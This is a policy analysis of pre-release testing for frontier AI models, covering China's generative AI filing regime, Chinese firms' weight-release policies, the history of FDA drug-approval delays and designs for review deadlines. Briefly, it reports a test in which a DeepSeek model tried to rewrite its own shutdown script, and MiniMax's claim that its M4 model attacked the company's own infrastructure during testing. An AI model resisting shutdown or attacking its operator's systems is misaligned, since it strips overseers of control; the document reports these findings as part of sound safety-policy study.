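The 2022 regulation gives officials 30 working days to accept an algorithm filing, but the period starts only once the documents are complete. Such a limit does little to help a company whose model officials keep sending back for changes.

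In the best-known case, Baidu opened its chatbot Ernie Bot to invited users on 16 March 2023 and to everyone on 31 August, after receiving approval. The gap was five and a half months, but for most of that time the regulation was not yet in force and Baidu was still improving the model.

Testing can account for very little of such a wait. The minimum samples total 1,600 questions, which a model can answer in a day. Even with human graders, the job should take about a week. The rest presumably goes on paperwork, queues and repeated adjustments. Opponents of an American mandate could fairly cite this as an example of how a quick test can turn into a wait of several months.

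The Cyberspace Administration of China publishes how many services complete its filing process, but not how long they wait. According to its *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), 1,245 services had completed the full filing by 31 October 2026. Another 955 applications that run on an already approved model had completed a simpler local registration.

| Period | New filings | Average per month | Total at the end |
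|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 238 | 20 | 302 |
| 2025 | 446 | 37 | 748 |
| January–February 2026 | 48 | 24 | 796 |
| March–June 2026 | 192 | 48 | 988 |
| July–August 2026 | 124 | 62 | 1,112 |
| September–October 2026 | 133 | 67 | 1,245 |

The earlier totals come from Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*, MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), AppInChina's *What is China’s AIGC Filing?* and Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026).

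The CAC now approves more than three times as many services a month as in 2024. This doesn't prove that each company waits less. In a steady queue,

average wait = applications pending ÷ approvals per month

With a hypothetical 200 applications pending, the average wait would have been ten months at the 2024 pace of approvals and would be three months at the latest pace. But many more companies are applying now, and the CAC lists only successful filings, so outsiders can't tell how many are waiting. In 2024 a lawyer said the agency was struggling to keep up and was considering a full review only for riskier models. That August its head, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to streamline the process and reduce companies' costs. The rise in approvals suggests that he increased capacity, but Baidu's wait of five and a half months would still fall within the range that consultants gave three years later.

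Companies may not need a full review for every new version. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and had reached GLM-5.4 by the end of November. If each version had needed three to six months of review, the reviews would have had to overlap. In September and October, the CAC recorded 133 new filings and only one change to an existing filing. This also suggests that most updates to an approved service go ahead without a full review. If so, the Chinese system delays newcomers much more than established developers.

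### What the rules leave out

The 2023 regulation applies to services that a company offers to the public inside China, which leaves out a good deal:

| Activity | What the company has to do |
|---|---|
| Offer a chatbot or programming interface to the Chinese public, using its own or a modified model | Full filing |
| Offer an application that runs on someone else's approved model | Local registration, two to three months |
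| Research a model or use it internally | Nothing under this regulation |
| Supply other businesses only | Usually nothing, though officials sometimes define "the public" broadly |
| Serve only customers abroad | Nothing under this regulation |
| Publish weights | No filing for the publication itself |

According to AppInChina, a Chinese company that downloads published weights and runs them as a public service must make its own full filing.

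Because internal use is exempt, a Chinese developer can use a model that is still under review to help train its next one. Delays therefore don't accumulate from one model to the next, as they might if an American review limited what a developer's own staff could do. The exemption for foreign customers matters even more for the race with America. Bit Wise suggests that some companies may launch abroad first while they wait for approval at home. A six-month wait could then delay a company's launch in China without delaying it in America or Europe.

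Recent releases suggest that developers decide for themselves when to publish weights. Wen's *MiniMax 发布旗舰模型 M4* (2026) reports that MiniMax, a Shanghai company, started selling access to its M4 model in China and abroad on 3 December 2026. MiniMax held back the weights. TrustList's software directory listing, *MiniMax M4* (2026), reports that the company will publish them after safety evaluations by its own staff and a third party, which it hopes to finish within weeks. CAC approval isn't among the conditions. Z.ai carried out its own security reviews before releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 in stages.

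Both cases suggest that publishing weights needs no separate approval. They don't prove that the weights came out before the CAC had approved the same model as a service, because the CAC's lists don't include the dates when developers publish weights. Officials can also pressure a company without a formal rule, and outsiders would probably not hear of it.

### What officials test for

The 31 risks in the 2024 standard fall into five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial misconduct such as copying trade secrets, violations of people's rights, and unreliable answers in services where accuracy matters. The first group includes calls to overthrow the government or split the country. None of the 31 specifically covers helping someone hack a bank or make a virus. Everyone Bit Wise interviewed agreed that officials put content first when they question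 a model, though the CAC doesn't publish what they ask.

Chinese policy has since begun to address dangerous capabilities, but mostly outside the filing process. The government's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, released in September 2026, explicitly covers loss of control (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*, Bloomberg column). Officials have also announced plans for a law covering the whole life cycle of AI. The framework is a policy document, and the law doesn't exist yet. Neither has so far added a compulsory test for hacking or biological weapons to the steps above.

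Chinese companies have done more on their own, though they started late. Of 857 model releases between 2021 and mid-September 2026, about 31 (3.6 percent) came with a safety report from the developer. Some companies may have tested without publishing. In September 2025, DIGITIMES relayed a report that DeepSeek had privately completed an evaluation of frontier risks, and experts said Chinese firms keep such results private to avoid alarming the market. In autumn 2026, Tencent published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model that included outside evaluations of frontier risks, a first for a major Chinese AI company. Moonshot weakened the hacking abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Alibaba kept the stronger version of its flagship model closed.

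Approval of a hosted service is poor evidence about the model's weights. In one of the new tests, Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite the script that would shut it down in 40 percent of runs without the provider's filters and 12 percent with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). An official with a test account sees the filtered service, while someone who downloads the weights gets the model without the filters.

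### DeepSeek and MiniMax set their own limits

About a week after that result, on 3 December, DeepSeek published a policy that treats the two ways of releasing a model separately. A model that passes as a hosted service doesn't automatically qualify for publication, and DeepSeek will test any candidate for publication without the service's filters. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) lists four areas of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In each area DeepSeek puts the new model in one of three tiers:

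- **L1:** weaker than the best open-weight model already available. DeepSeek may publish the weights after ordinary safety checks.
- **L2:** at least as capable as the best open-weight model, but behind the leading closed ones. DeepSeek has to analyse how close the model comes to its red lines, reduce the risks and get approval from its ethics committee.
- **L3:** level with the leading closed models or ahead of them. DeepSeek may publish the weights only with documented evidence of a sufficient safety margin.

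The reasoning behind L1 is sound, because weights that add nothing to what people can already download add little danger. But L1 also makes DeepSeek's caution depend on its least careful competitor. If another company published weights that were very good at hacking, a DeepSeek model in L2 could drop to L1 without becoming any safer. OpenAI's clause about rivals without comparable safeguards has a similar weakness.

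The strictest tier, L3, may also rarely apply, because few DeepSeek models will reach it while the best Chinese models trail American ones by several months. The policy could therefore slow DeepSeek down most when it catches up. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, an article for the business news outlet Yicai, reports that the ethics committee has at least seven members from DeepSeek's management and staff, and invites outside experts when necessary. Liu doubts that companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with profit. This doubt is reasonable for a committee of employees, and it applies equally to OpenAI's internal advisory group.

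MiniMax's delay is more concrete, since M4 exists and its weights don't yet have a release date. The company weakened some of the model's hacking abilities in the public version and will offer those abilities separately to approved research institutions. Anthropic staged access to Mythos in much the same way. MiniMax's approach delays the download by a few weeks but doesn't delay the hosted service. The delay may also bring in revenue, because customers who can't download the model have to pay MiniMax to use it.

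The Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, presented both companies' decisions as proof of Chinese responsibility. Ma (2026), in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*, reports MiniMax's claims that in testing M4 broke published encryption schemes that nobody was known to have broken, found serious unknown flaws in widely used software, and attacked MiniMax's own infrastructure. These are good reasons to hold a model back, but announcing them also advertises the model. The article then criticizes Dario Amodei, who had just argued that American companies should pause only as part of a global move that included China, and quotes an expert who accuses such people of using safety as a tool. The article is reliable evidence of what MiniMax announced and of how Beijing wants foreigners to see it, but poor evidence that Chinese developers are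 more careful than American ones.

### What can Americans conclude from China?

Thorbecke thinks recent Chinese safety work is "punching holes" in the argument that America can't slow down because of China. China's filing system is stronger evidence against that argument than the voluntary safety work. It is wrong to claim that Chinese companies face no checks, because the government has required approval before release since 2023, and approval may take months. In those years Chinese developers came within about seven months of the American frontier, so a compulsory check before release evidently doesn't have to ruin an AI industry.

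An American mandate might not be as harmless. Chinese developers can sell abroad and publish weights while they wait, whereas a rule like Sexton's would hold back American companies in their largest market. A Chinese company that waits four months for approval also doesn't lose customers at home to OpenAI or Anthropic, which don't offer their models in China, and its domestic competitors face the same filing. And nobody knows how close Chinese developers would have come to American ones without the filing.

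The tests differ as well. China's system shows that companies can operate under an exam of a few thousand questions, mostly about content. It doesn't show how burdensome a five-week assessment in which experts attack a model's safeguards would be. If the planned law added such an assessment, the comparison would become much more useful. Whether the law covered model weights would matter even more, because covering them would delay the releases that compete with American models abroad.

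After meeting Xi Jinping at the APEC summit in Shenzhen in November, Trump told reporters they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary, though he gave no details. If both countries required comparable tests before release, the objection that rivals keep moving while a developer waits would no longer apply between them. For now, an American developer that has to wait can't count on its Chinese competitors waiting too, except before releasing models in China.

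## What does the history of drug approval show about delay?

In 1962 Congress began requiring drug companies to prove that a new medicine works, as well as that it is safe, before selling it. Companies introduced about 42 new drugs a year in the United States in the 12 years before the change and about 16 a year in the eight years after it. Many medicines also reached American patients years later than British patients, a gap that became known as the drug lag. This history matters to the AI debate because, as Castro reports, Kevin Hassett compared AI review to drug approval when he suggested that advanced models should be "proven safe" before release.

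### What the 1962 law changed

From 1938, companies had to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe. If the agency didn't object within 60 days, which it could extend to 180, the company could start selling. Thalidomide, a sedative, later caused severe deformities in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. The FDA had kept it off the American market under the 1938 law, though some American doctors had received it for trials. Public alarm still led Congress to pass the Kefauver-Harris amendments, although Senator Estes Kefauver's main concern had been high prices for drugs of doubtful value.

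The amendments required proof of effectiveness, gave the FDA control over clinical trials and removed the agency's deadline. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, estimated how many new drugs companies would have introduced without the amendments. He used data from 1948 to 1962 to model how the number of new drugs depended on prescription sales, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already invented. The model predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962. The actual number was about 25 lower, and Peltzman attributed the whole difference to the amendments.

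The drop in new drugs after the 1962 law would have harmed nobody if the missing drugs were useless. Peltzman reasoned that if companies had been selling many useless drugs before the law, doctors would have stopped prescribing them after some experience. But drugs introduced from 1960 to 1962 averaged 8.3 percent of prescriptions in their categories after one year and the same share after four. He concluded that the law had prevented little waste and had cost patients about $330 million to $400 million a year in lost benefits, equivalent to a tax of 5 to 10 percent on prescriptions.

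That figure leaves out any gain in safety, which Peltzman treated in a separate work. His evidence on quality is also less one-sided than his conclusion. When he sorted drugs by the American Medical Association's evaluations, 16 of 80 (20 percent) from just before the law looked ineffective or poor value, compared with 9 of 94 (about 10 percent) from after it. Peltzman gave the difference little weight because it could have been chance and the money wasted was small either way.

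### New drugs became rarer elsewhere too

Britain, France and Germany also saw fewer new drugs in these years. Alexander Schmidt, who headed the FDA in the mid-1970s, thought companies everywhere were running out of easy discoveries. Thalidomide may also have frightened doctors and drug companies. The economist Stanley Lebergott told Congress that this fear would have reduced the number of adventurous new drugs even if the FDA had done nothing.

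Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978), in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, criticized Peltzman for blaming the law for everything his model couldn't explain. They used Britain as a comparison because it introduced safety reviews in 1963 but didn't require proof of effectiveness until 1971. The table gives the number of new drugs that each country's companies discovered and introduced per million inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending.

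| | 1960–61 | 1966–70 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.232 | 0.039 | About sixfold |
| Britain | 0.408 | 0.144 | About threefold |

If the causes of the British fall were also at work in America, they explain a threefold drop there, and the law explains roughly the remaining factor of two. In their fuller analysis, Grabowski and colleagues estimated that the law had multiplied the cost of each new drug by 1.8 to 2.3, which was more than a third of the total increase. That estimate may be too low, because British companies that wanted to sell in America also had to meet American rules. Peltzman was probably right that the law greatly reduced innovation, but not that it caused the whole decline.

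### The drug lag

In *Introduction of new therapeutic drugs in the United States and Great Britain*, Wardell (1973) compared when new drugs went on sale in the two countries from 1962 to 1971. Nearly four times as many drugs were available only in Britain as only in the United States. Among drugs that reached both countries at different times, about twice as many came to Britain first.

Wardell and Lasagna's *Regulation and Drug Development* (1975) looked at particular drugs, because these counts don't show whether Americans were worse off. The United States got cromolyn sodium, which helps prevent asthma attacks, five and a half years after Britain, and was the 56th country to get it. Britain also had a new type of sleeping pill, much safer in overdose than barbiturates, five years before America did. Wardell and Lasagna estimated that at least 3,700 Americans died of accidental poisoning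 by sedatives and sleeping pills in that time, and that the newer type could have prevented about a third of the deaths. That fraction is rough, because it is based on how often doctors in New Zealand prescribed the safer pill.

They also looked for dangerous drugs that America had avoided by waiting, and found few. One was ibufenac, an arthritis drug that its maker withdrew in Britain because it damaged the liver. They concluded that the United States had lost more than it gained.

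Britain was an unusually fast country to compare the United States with. According to *The drug lag issue*, a review of this research, most studies found the shortest delays in Britain and West Germany, and long ones in the United States, Sweden and Norway. The American lag behind Britain narrowed between 1972 and 1974, while the FDA modernized its reviews and Britain made its own more formal. The 1962 law was still in force, so the length of the lag must have depended partly on how officials applied the law.

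### Two kinds of error

When the FDA approves a harmful drug, doctors can identify the victims, and Congress can question officials. When it delays a good drug, patients die of the disease they already had, and their families seldom learn that a medicine sold abroad might have helped. Wardell and Lasagna wrote that deaths from a failure to introduce a drug had so far "gone unremarked". Economists who tried to measure both kinds of error got an "exceedingly chilly reception" from policymakers, according to a 1977 essay on the Cato Institute's website.

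A small example shows how this can distort a decision. Suppose companies submit ten drugs, and the reviewers don't know which one is harmful. Each of the nine good drugs would save 20 lives a month, so every month of review costs 180 lives. The harmful one would kill 5,000 people before anyone withdrew it. A longer review is more likely to identify it. (All the numbers are invented.)

| Length of review | Chance of catching the harmful drug | Deaths from waiting | Expected deaths from the harmful drug | Total |
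|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 6 months | 60% | 1,080 | 2,000 | 3,080 |
| 12 months | 80% | 2,160 | 1,000 | 3,160 |
| 24 months | 90% | 4,320 | 500 | 4,820 |

Six months is the best of these review lengths, and 24 months is barely better than no review. But the public sees only the deaths from the harmful drug, which are lowest with the longest review, so reviewers who want to avoid blame will take too long.

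Hiring more reviewers can reduce both errors. If a larger staff could do 12 months' work in six, the total would fall to 1,080 + 1,000 = 2,080 deaths, fewer than in any row of the table.

### How the lag closed

By the late 1960s, FDA approval took 27 months on average, up from seven in 1962, according to Grabowski and colleagues. New drugs continued to reach the United States later than Britain for another two decades. *The drug lag*, a later comparison of the two countries, found an average lag of 1.9 years for both 1978–1982 and 1983–1987. By then, Britain had 70 drugs that the United States lacked, and the United States had 54 that Britain lacked, a smaller gap than before. Econlib, an online economics encyclopedia, cites a Tufts University figure that 72 percent of the 46 drugs the FDA approved in 1985 and 1986 had already been on sale abroad, for an average of five and a half years.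 That average is higher partly because it excludes drugs that weren't available abroad earlier.

Patients also began to draw public attention to the harm caused by delays. In 1988 AIDS activists demonstrated outside the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs.

The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 let the FDA charge companies for reviewing their applications and use the money to hire more reviewers. Companies still had to prove that their drugs worked. In return for the fees, the agency accepted target dates for its decisions, which can affect what reviewers decide as well as when they decide it.

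Nicholas Downing of Yale and colleagues (2012) compared drugs approved from 2001 to 2010 in the United States, the European Union and Canada. HMP Global Learning Network's *Three Regulatory Agencies Comparison* gives the sample as 225 American, 186 European and 99 Canadian approvals. The median review took 322 days at the FDA, 366 at the European agency and 393 in Canada. RAPS, a society for regulatory specialists, reports that 64 percent of the drugs approved in both the United States and Europe reached American patients first. Of the drugs approved in both the United States and Canada, 86 percent reached American patients first.

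The FDA was faster on average but less predictable. RAPS (2012) reports that the agency approved the cancer drug Gleevec in fewer than 80 days, while some of its reviews took nearly four years. The FDA approved 62 percent of applications in the first round of review, compared with 96 percent in Europe. The study covered only drugs that eventually won approval, so the other 38 percent were approved after another round.

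The American lead in speed has since grown. For 2019 to 2021, *An Evaluation of the Swissmedic Regulatory Framework for New Active Substances* gives median approval times of 244 days in the United States, 428 in the European Union and 447 in Switzerland. American patients are often the first to get new drugs partly because companies also choose to apply there early. *FDA first to global follow-on*, a 2026 study of cancer drugs that the FDA had approved through a fast track, found that for those that went through Europe's standard process, companies had applied in Europe a median of 521 days after applying in America.

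Critics still consider the FDA slow. The Washington Examiner's *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* points out that the agency approved 46 new drugs in 2025 and 50 in 2024, about as many as a decade ago, although companies are now testing many more. But drugs in trials aren't yet waiting for an FDA decision, and many fail. The recent totals are also slightly above the average before 1962.

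### Was the extra speed worth it?

*Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) weighs the benefits of faster review against the loss of safety. An earlier version, *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (2005), estimates that the user-fee law saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that the loss from reduced safety was at most 56,000. This upper limit is cautious because it includes all the drugs that companies submitted under the first two user-fee laws and later withdrew for safety reasons, some of which the FDA might have approved under the old system too.

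Philipson and Sun put the gain at $18 billion to $31 billion, against a safety cost of at most $5.6 billion to $16.6 billion. Dividing the dollar gain by the gain in life-years gives $100,000 per life-year. The life-years are therefore an economic gain, including drug companies' profits, converted at $100,000 a year, rather than a count of patients who lived longer.

A bigger problem with the estimate of harm is that it relied on side effects reported to the FDA, and most side effects go unreported. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and colleagues estimated in 2005 that the withdrawn painkiller Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 cases of serious heart disease in the United States. If 44 percent of those cases were fatal and each person who died lost 16 years of life, Vioxx alone caused the loss of roughly 600,000 to a million life-years, at least twice the gain from faster reviews.

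The user-fee law clearly made reviews faster, but nobody can say with confidence whether it saved lives overall. A senior FDA official dismissed Graham's estimate of Vioxx deaths as the product of a mathematical model, and it is unclear whether a slower FDA would have rejected the drug. A single mistake about a widely used product can outweigh the benefit of many quick, correct decisions.

### The first product of its kind

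The first company to bring out a new kind of product can also wait longer than average for approval. Stern (2017), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, found that the first company to bring out a new kind of high-risk medical device spent 7.2 months, or 34 percent, longer in approval than the companies that followed. The first company therefore waited about 28 months and followers about 21. Stern estimates that the extra wait cost at least 7 percent of the total expense of bringing such a device to market.

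The novelty of the technology explained little of the pioneers' longer wait. Approval was faster when the FDA had published objective guidelines, which suggests that pioneers waited partly because officials had not yet settled how to judge their products. Earlier studies of drugs had found an advantage for early entrants, so a longer wait for pioneers isn't inevitable.

Lighter rules can help when products are familiar. Rogers (2023), in *Regulating the Innovators*, compared established types of medical device for which the FDA relaxed its rules with types for which it didn't. Relaxing the rules increased the number and quality of new devices, most of all among small companies with little experience of regulation. It also brought in more competitors and lowered the prices of procedures that used the devices.

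### Is a frontier model like a drug?

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell doubt that simply copying drug approval would work for AI. Regulators would struggle to define the product, and nobody can give reliable odds for the harms, which could also spread from one person to another. Many companies also take part in building and running an AI system. But Carpenter and Ezell don't rule out approval for AI, and think that better tests and experience with other AI rules could solve some of these problems.

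Between 1962 and the late 1960s, the time needed to approve a drug grew by 20 months, while a thorough AI test might take five weeks. The drug delay was worse for people who needed the product, but the comparison is closer for companies. An American patent then lasted 17 years, so 20 months used up about a tenth of it, whereas a 30-day test would be half as long as OpenAI's usual interval between releases.

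Patents also protect a drug company from imitators after launch, and since 1984 American companies have been able to recover some of the patent time they lose in review. AI developers have no similar protection for what their models can do. Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 at front-end coding about five weeks after Fable first came out. The drug record therefore understates how much a month's delay can cost an AI company, though rivals also have to wait longer to distill the delayed model.

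Peltzman's main finding, a fall in new drugs, is unlikely to recur with frontier AI. The 1962 law reduced the number of drugs mostly by making each one more expensive to develop. Testing would probably add less than 2 percent to the cost of training a frontier model, too little to stop many projects. Requiring a new laboratory uplift trial for every model would be closer to the drug system.

Drugs mostly harm the people who take them, but a model used for hacking harms people who never agreed to its use. Peltzman measured a drug's value by whether doctors kept prescribing it, and sales of the drugs that experts doubted fell over time. The same measure could overstate the value of a model that is good at hacking, because criminals would buy more of it as they learned how well it worked. Wardell and Lasagna thought doctors should weigh the risks for each patient, but nobody plays that role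 for the victim when a criminal opens an account.

The best length of review also depends on how much harm a product could do. If the harmful product in the numerical example killed 50,000 people instead of 5,000, the 24-month review would be the best choice, with 9,320 expected deaths compared with 21,080 for the six-month review. People who expect AI catastrophes and people who don't can therefore agree about the history of drug approval and still disagree about how long to test AI.

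All this assumes the test works. If a six-month review caught the original harmful drug only 10 percent of the time, expected deaths would be 5,580, more than with no review. Clinical trials can miss rare side effects, as Vioxx showed, but they measure what happens to patients. Most AI tests measure something less direct, such as answers to questions about biology. This is a good reason to limit mandatory tests to dangers that testers can measure fairly well, such as hacking.

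A drug stays the same after approval, but developers update models every few weeks, so an approval can soon be out of date. Rogers's results support lighter review for small updates, if regulators can tell which updates are small. Developers can also repair a model, as Anthropic did when it trained a new filter for Fable within weeks, while a drug company can only withdraw a pill or change its label. A mistaken approval is therefore easier to correct for a hosted model than for a drug, but not for published weights, which nobody can recall.

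For AI, the harm from delaying a good product may be easier to see than the harm from approving a bad one, the reverse of the pattern for drugs. Patients in the 1960s mostly didn't know what they were missing, but AI customers know when a company has a new model waiting, and the developer can complain to the president. A hospital that suffers a cyberattack may never find out which model the attackers used. Officials reviewing AI could therefore face more pressure to approve than the FDA did. Castro warns that once release requires permission, technical decisions "inevitably become political ones". Political pressure could lead to hasty approvals as well as unfair delays.

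Stern's penalty for pioneers probably does carry over to AI. If testers took a third longer on the first model with a new kind of ability, a five-week test would take about 12 more days. American developers would usually face this delay, since they tend to reach new abilities first, and Chinese companies selling in America would later face tests that officials already knew how to run. Publishing the criteria would reduce the delay, but the White House has kept its review framework secret.

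The user-fee law is the most useful precedent because it shortened the wait for approval without abolishing the testing requirement. A fee of $2 million on each of 20 models a year would raise $40 million, more than twice CAISI's current budget. For a large developer, the fee would cost less than delaying a new model by a day. But some critics think that depending on company fees makes the FDA too willing to approve drugs. An AI testing body would have the same problem, and it would be worse because only a handful of developers would be paying the fees.

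## Can a fixed maximum review window limit the cost?

A maximum review window would limit the delay to an AI model only if the developer could release the model once the time ran out. The 1992 user-fee law gave the FDA target dates for its decisions, but a drug company still can't start selling when the agency misses one. Letting AI developers release at the deadline would keep a slow review from holding them up, but some models would reach the public before anyone had finished testing them.

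### Four kinds of deadline

Deadlines differ mainly in what happens if the reviewer hasn't decided in time.

| Kind of deadline | If the reviewer hasn't decided in time | American example |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The applicant keeps waiting | FDA drug review goals |
| Approval by default | The applicant may go ahead | First trials of a new drug, changes to cell towers |
| Refusal by default | The applicant may treat the silence as a refusal and go to court | Injury claims against the federal government |
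| Extendable clock | The reviewer may already have stopped or lengthened the period | Mergers, some encryption exports |

The FDA currently aims to act on 90 percent of standard applications for new drugs within ten months of the filing date, which comes 60 days after the application arrives. For priority drugs, the goal is six months. The FDA can meet the goal either by approving the drug or by sending a letter that refuses approval and lists the problems. If the company sends in major new material during the review, the FDA can add three months.

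Before first giving a new drug to people, a company sends its plans to the FDA and waits 30 days. It may then start the trial unless the FDA has ordered a "clinical hold", in which case it must wait until the FDA lifts the hold. Approval by default is a modest risk here because a first trial involves few people and the FDA can stop it at any time.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) applies approval by default, or deemed approval, to some equipment on existing cell towers. If a company's changes wouldn't substantially alter the tower's size, the local government has 60 days to decide. If it misses that deadline, the application is granted once the company notifies it in writing.

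Treating a missed deadline as a refusal can help an applicant, because a refusal can be challenged in court. Under the Federal Tort Claims Act, someone seeking compensation for an injury must first ask the agency responsible. If the agency doesn't decide within six months, the claimant can treat the delay as a refusal and sue. A drug company still waiting for a decision after the review deadline has no refusal to challenge.

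Companies planning a large merger must notify both federal antitrust agencies and usually wait 30 days. If the agencies want more information, they issue a "second request", which extends the wait until 30 days after the companies have substantially complied. Only about 2 percent of reported deals get a second request, but those investigations often take close to a year. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act also lets the agencies challenge a merger after the waiting period ends.

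Exporters of some encryption products send the Commerce Department a classification request and may begin many exports 30 days later unless the department objects. But the department can put a request on "hold without action" to get more information, or for any other reason necessary to classify the product accurately, and days on hold don't count toward the 30. An AI developer offered a similar 30-day limit would need to know when the reviewer could pause the count before relying on a launch date.

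The power to extend a review can also prevent a disaster, as it did with thalidomide. The FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, repeatedly told the manufacturer that its application was incomplete, and each new submission restarted the 60 days that the 1938 law allowed for objections. The drug was still not on sale in the United States when doctors abroad linked it to birth defects in late 1961.

A late decision can also cost the agency money without letting the product onto the market. Health Canada refunds a quarter of the fee for many drug and device reviews when it misses its own time standard. This puts some pressure on the agency to finish on time, but a refund of that size would mean little to a developer losing tens of millions of dollars a week.

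### What deadlines do to decisions

The best-known evidence concerns the FDA's review goals. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that after the user-fee law the agency made many more of its approvals in the last weeks before a deadline. They then compared drugs approved in the final two months before the deadline with drugs approved at other times:

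| Later problem | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| New "black box" warning, the FDA's most serious | 4.4 | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Manufacturer stopped selling at least one form of the drug | 3.3 | 1.5 to 7.5 |

An odds ratio of 5.5 means that if, for example, 2 percent of the other drugs had to leave the market, about 10 percent of those approved just before the deadline did. The intervals are very wide because few drugs leave the market for safety reasons, so reclassifying a handful could change the result substantially.

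In a letter to the journal, FDA staff said that the data contained errors and that their own analysis did not support the conclusion. Carpenter and his colleagues corrected their data and still found the association. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay, Moffitt and Nall (2012) again found that approvals piled up before deadlines and that the drugs approved then had higher rates of withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. Evidence from the FDA's advisory committees suggested that this happens because deadlines cut into discussion late in the review.

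The drugs approved just before the deadline don't seem to have done worse merely because they were difficult cases. If drugs with clear evidence are approved early and difficult ones take longer, those approved after the deadline should have had the most problems, but they were in the comparison group that did better. The drugs may still have differed in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that regulators around the world approve more drugs in December, at the end of each month and just before national holidays. Those drugs caused more hospitalizations and deaths than drugs approved at other times. Haste is the more likely explanation, because there is no obvious reason why difficult drugs would come up for decision just before a holiday.

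Frakes and Wasserman followed American patent examiners through promotions that cut the time they had for each application (*Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, 2017). After promotion, the examiners checked applications less thoroughly and granted more of them, and the extra patents were of below-average quality.

None of these studies covers AI models. But the patent result is a reason to worry about a fixed window, because a tester who runs short of time is in much the same position as a newly promoted examiner.

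### Refusing to beat the clock

When an agency's silence counts as approval, an official who isn't ready to decide can also protect the agency by refusing. This has happened under the Clean Water Act. A company that needs a federal license for a dam usually also needs a certificate from the state that the project will meet water quality rules. If the state doesn't act by its deadline, which is at most a year, the company no longer needs the certificate.

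For years states avoided this by having companies withdraw and resubmit their requests. On the Klamath River, California and Oregon made this arrangement with the power company PacifiCorp, which submitted the same request every year for more than a decade. In 2019 a federal appeals court ruled in *Hoopa Valley Tribe v. FERC* that the states had given up their authority by agreeing to the arrangement.

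California's water board also refused requests outright. Shortly before the year ran out, it denied requests from the Turlock and Modesto irrigation districts because the environmental review it needed wasn't finished. The denials were "without prejudice", meaning the districts could apply again, and when they did, the board refused a second time. Both rounds of denials met the one-year limit but left the question of the dams undecided. In 2022 the same court accepted that the board had kept its power.

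These cases don't show how often officials do this. Legislators can reduce the temptation by allowing one extension. Minnesota gives cities 60 days to decide most zoning requests, and a request is approved automatically if the city misses the deadline. But a city can take up to 60 more days if it gives the applicant its reasons in writing before the first period ends.

An AI tester could reject a model to avoid missing the review deadline only if the law allowed it to. If a pass-or-fail mandate like Sexton's were combined with automatic approval at the deadline, a team with a half-finished test would have to either let the model through or fail it on little evidence.

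### AI proposals with a time limit

Some proposals would require government testing before release, including a 2025 bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, developers above a threshold of computing power would have to take part in an Energy Department testing program before selling a model. The delay from such a requirement depends heavily on what happens when the testers are late, and the 2026 proposals deal with that in different ways.

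| Proposal | Time limit | When the clock starts | Who can stop or extend it | What happens at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warner's bill | At least 21 calendar days before release | When the developer gives access | No provision for either side | The developer may release |
| OpenAI's blueprint | A period set by law, length left open | Left open | Left open | The developer may release "without penalty" |
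| FRONTIER Act | 45 days for a provisional government order, 90 for a final one | When the order is issued | The government can renew a final order | The order expires |
| Anthropic's framework | No fixed time for evaluation, but a set period for emergency measures | When the measure takes effect | A court can uphold the measure | The measure ends unless a court has upheld it |

The U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), introduced by Senator Mark Warner in July, is the most specific proposal. A developer would have to give the National Security Agency a frontier model's weights, and the software needed to run it, at least 21 calendar days before release. The NSA would then share guidance, which the developer could ignore. The law firm King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) points out that release doesn't depend on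 the NSA finishing its tests, and that the bill has no rule for tests that need more than 21 days.

Warner's bill therefore requires a wait but not a test, and it can delay a release by at most 21 days. That is 15 working days, five fewer than the EU's guidance suggests for most kinds of test.

The U.S. Senate bill's penalties are weak for the largest companies. The minimum fine is $100,000 a day, or $700,000 a week, while a week's delay would cost Anthropic about $65 million if a new model raised its revenue by 5 percent. The fine could be higher, but the bill also gives a developer seven days after a warning to correct the violation by withdrawing the model and giving the NSA access. Withdrawal wouldn't work for a model whose weights had been published.

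The size of the fine could also depend, oddly, on how fast the NSA works. The fine applies to developers that break the access rule, and it grows each day the model is available without the NSA's guidance. The NSA has no deadline for giving that guidance, so a developer that handed over its model late could owe more because the agency was slow, while one that handed it over on time would owe nothing, however long the guidance took.

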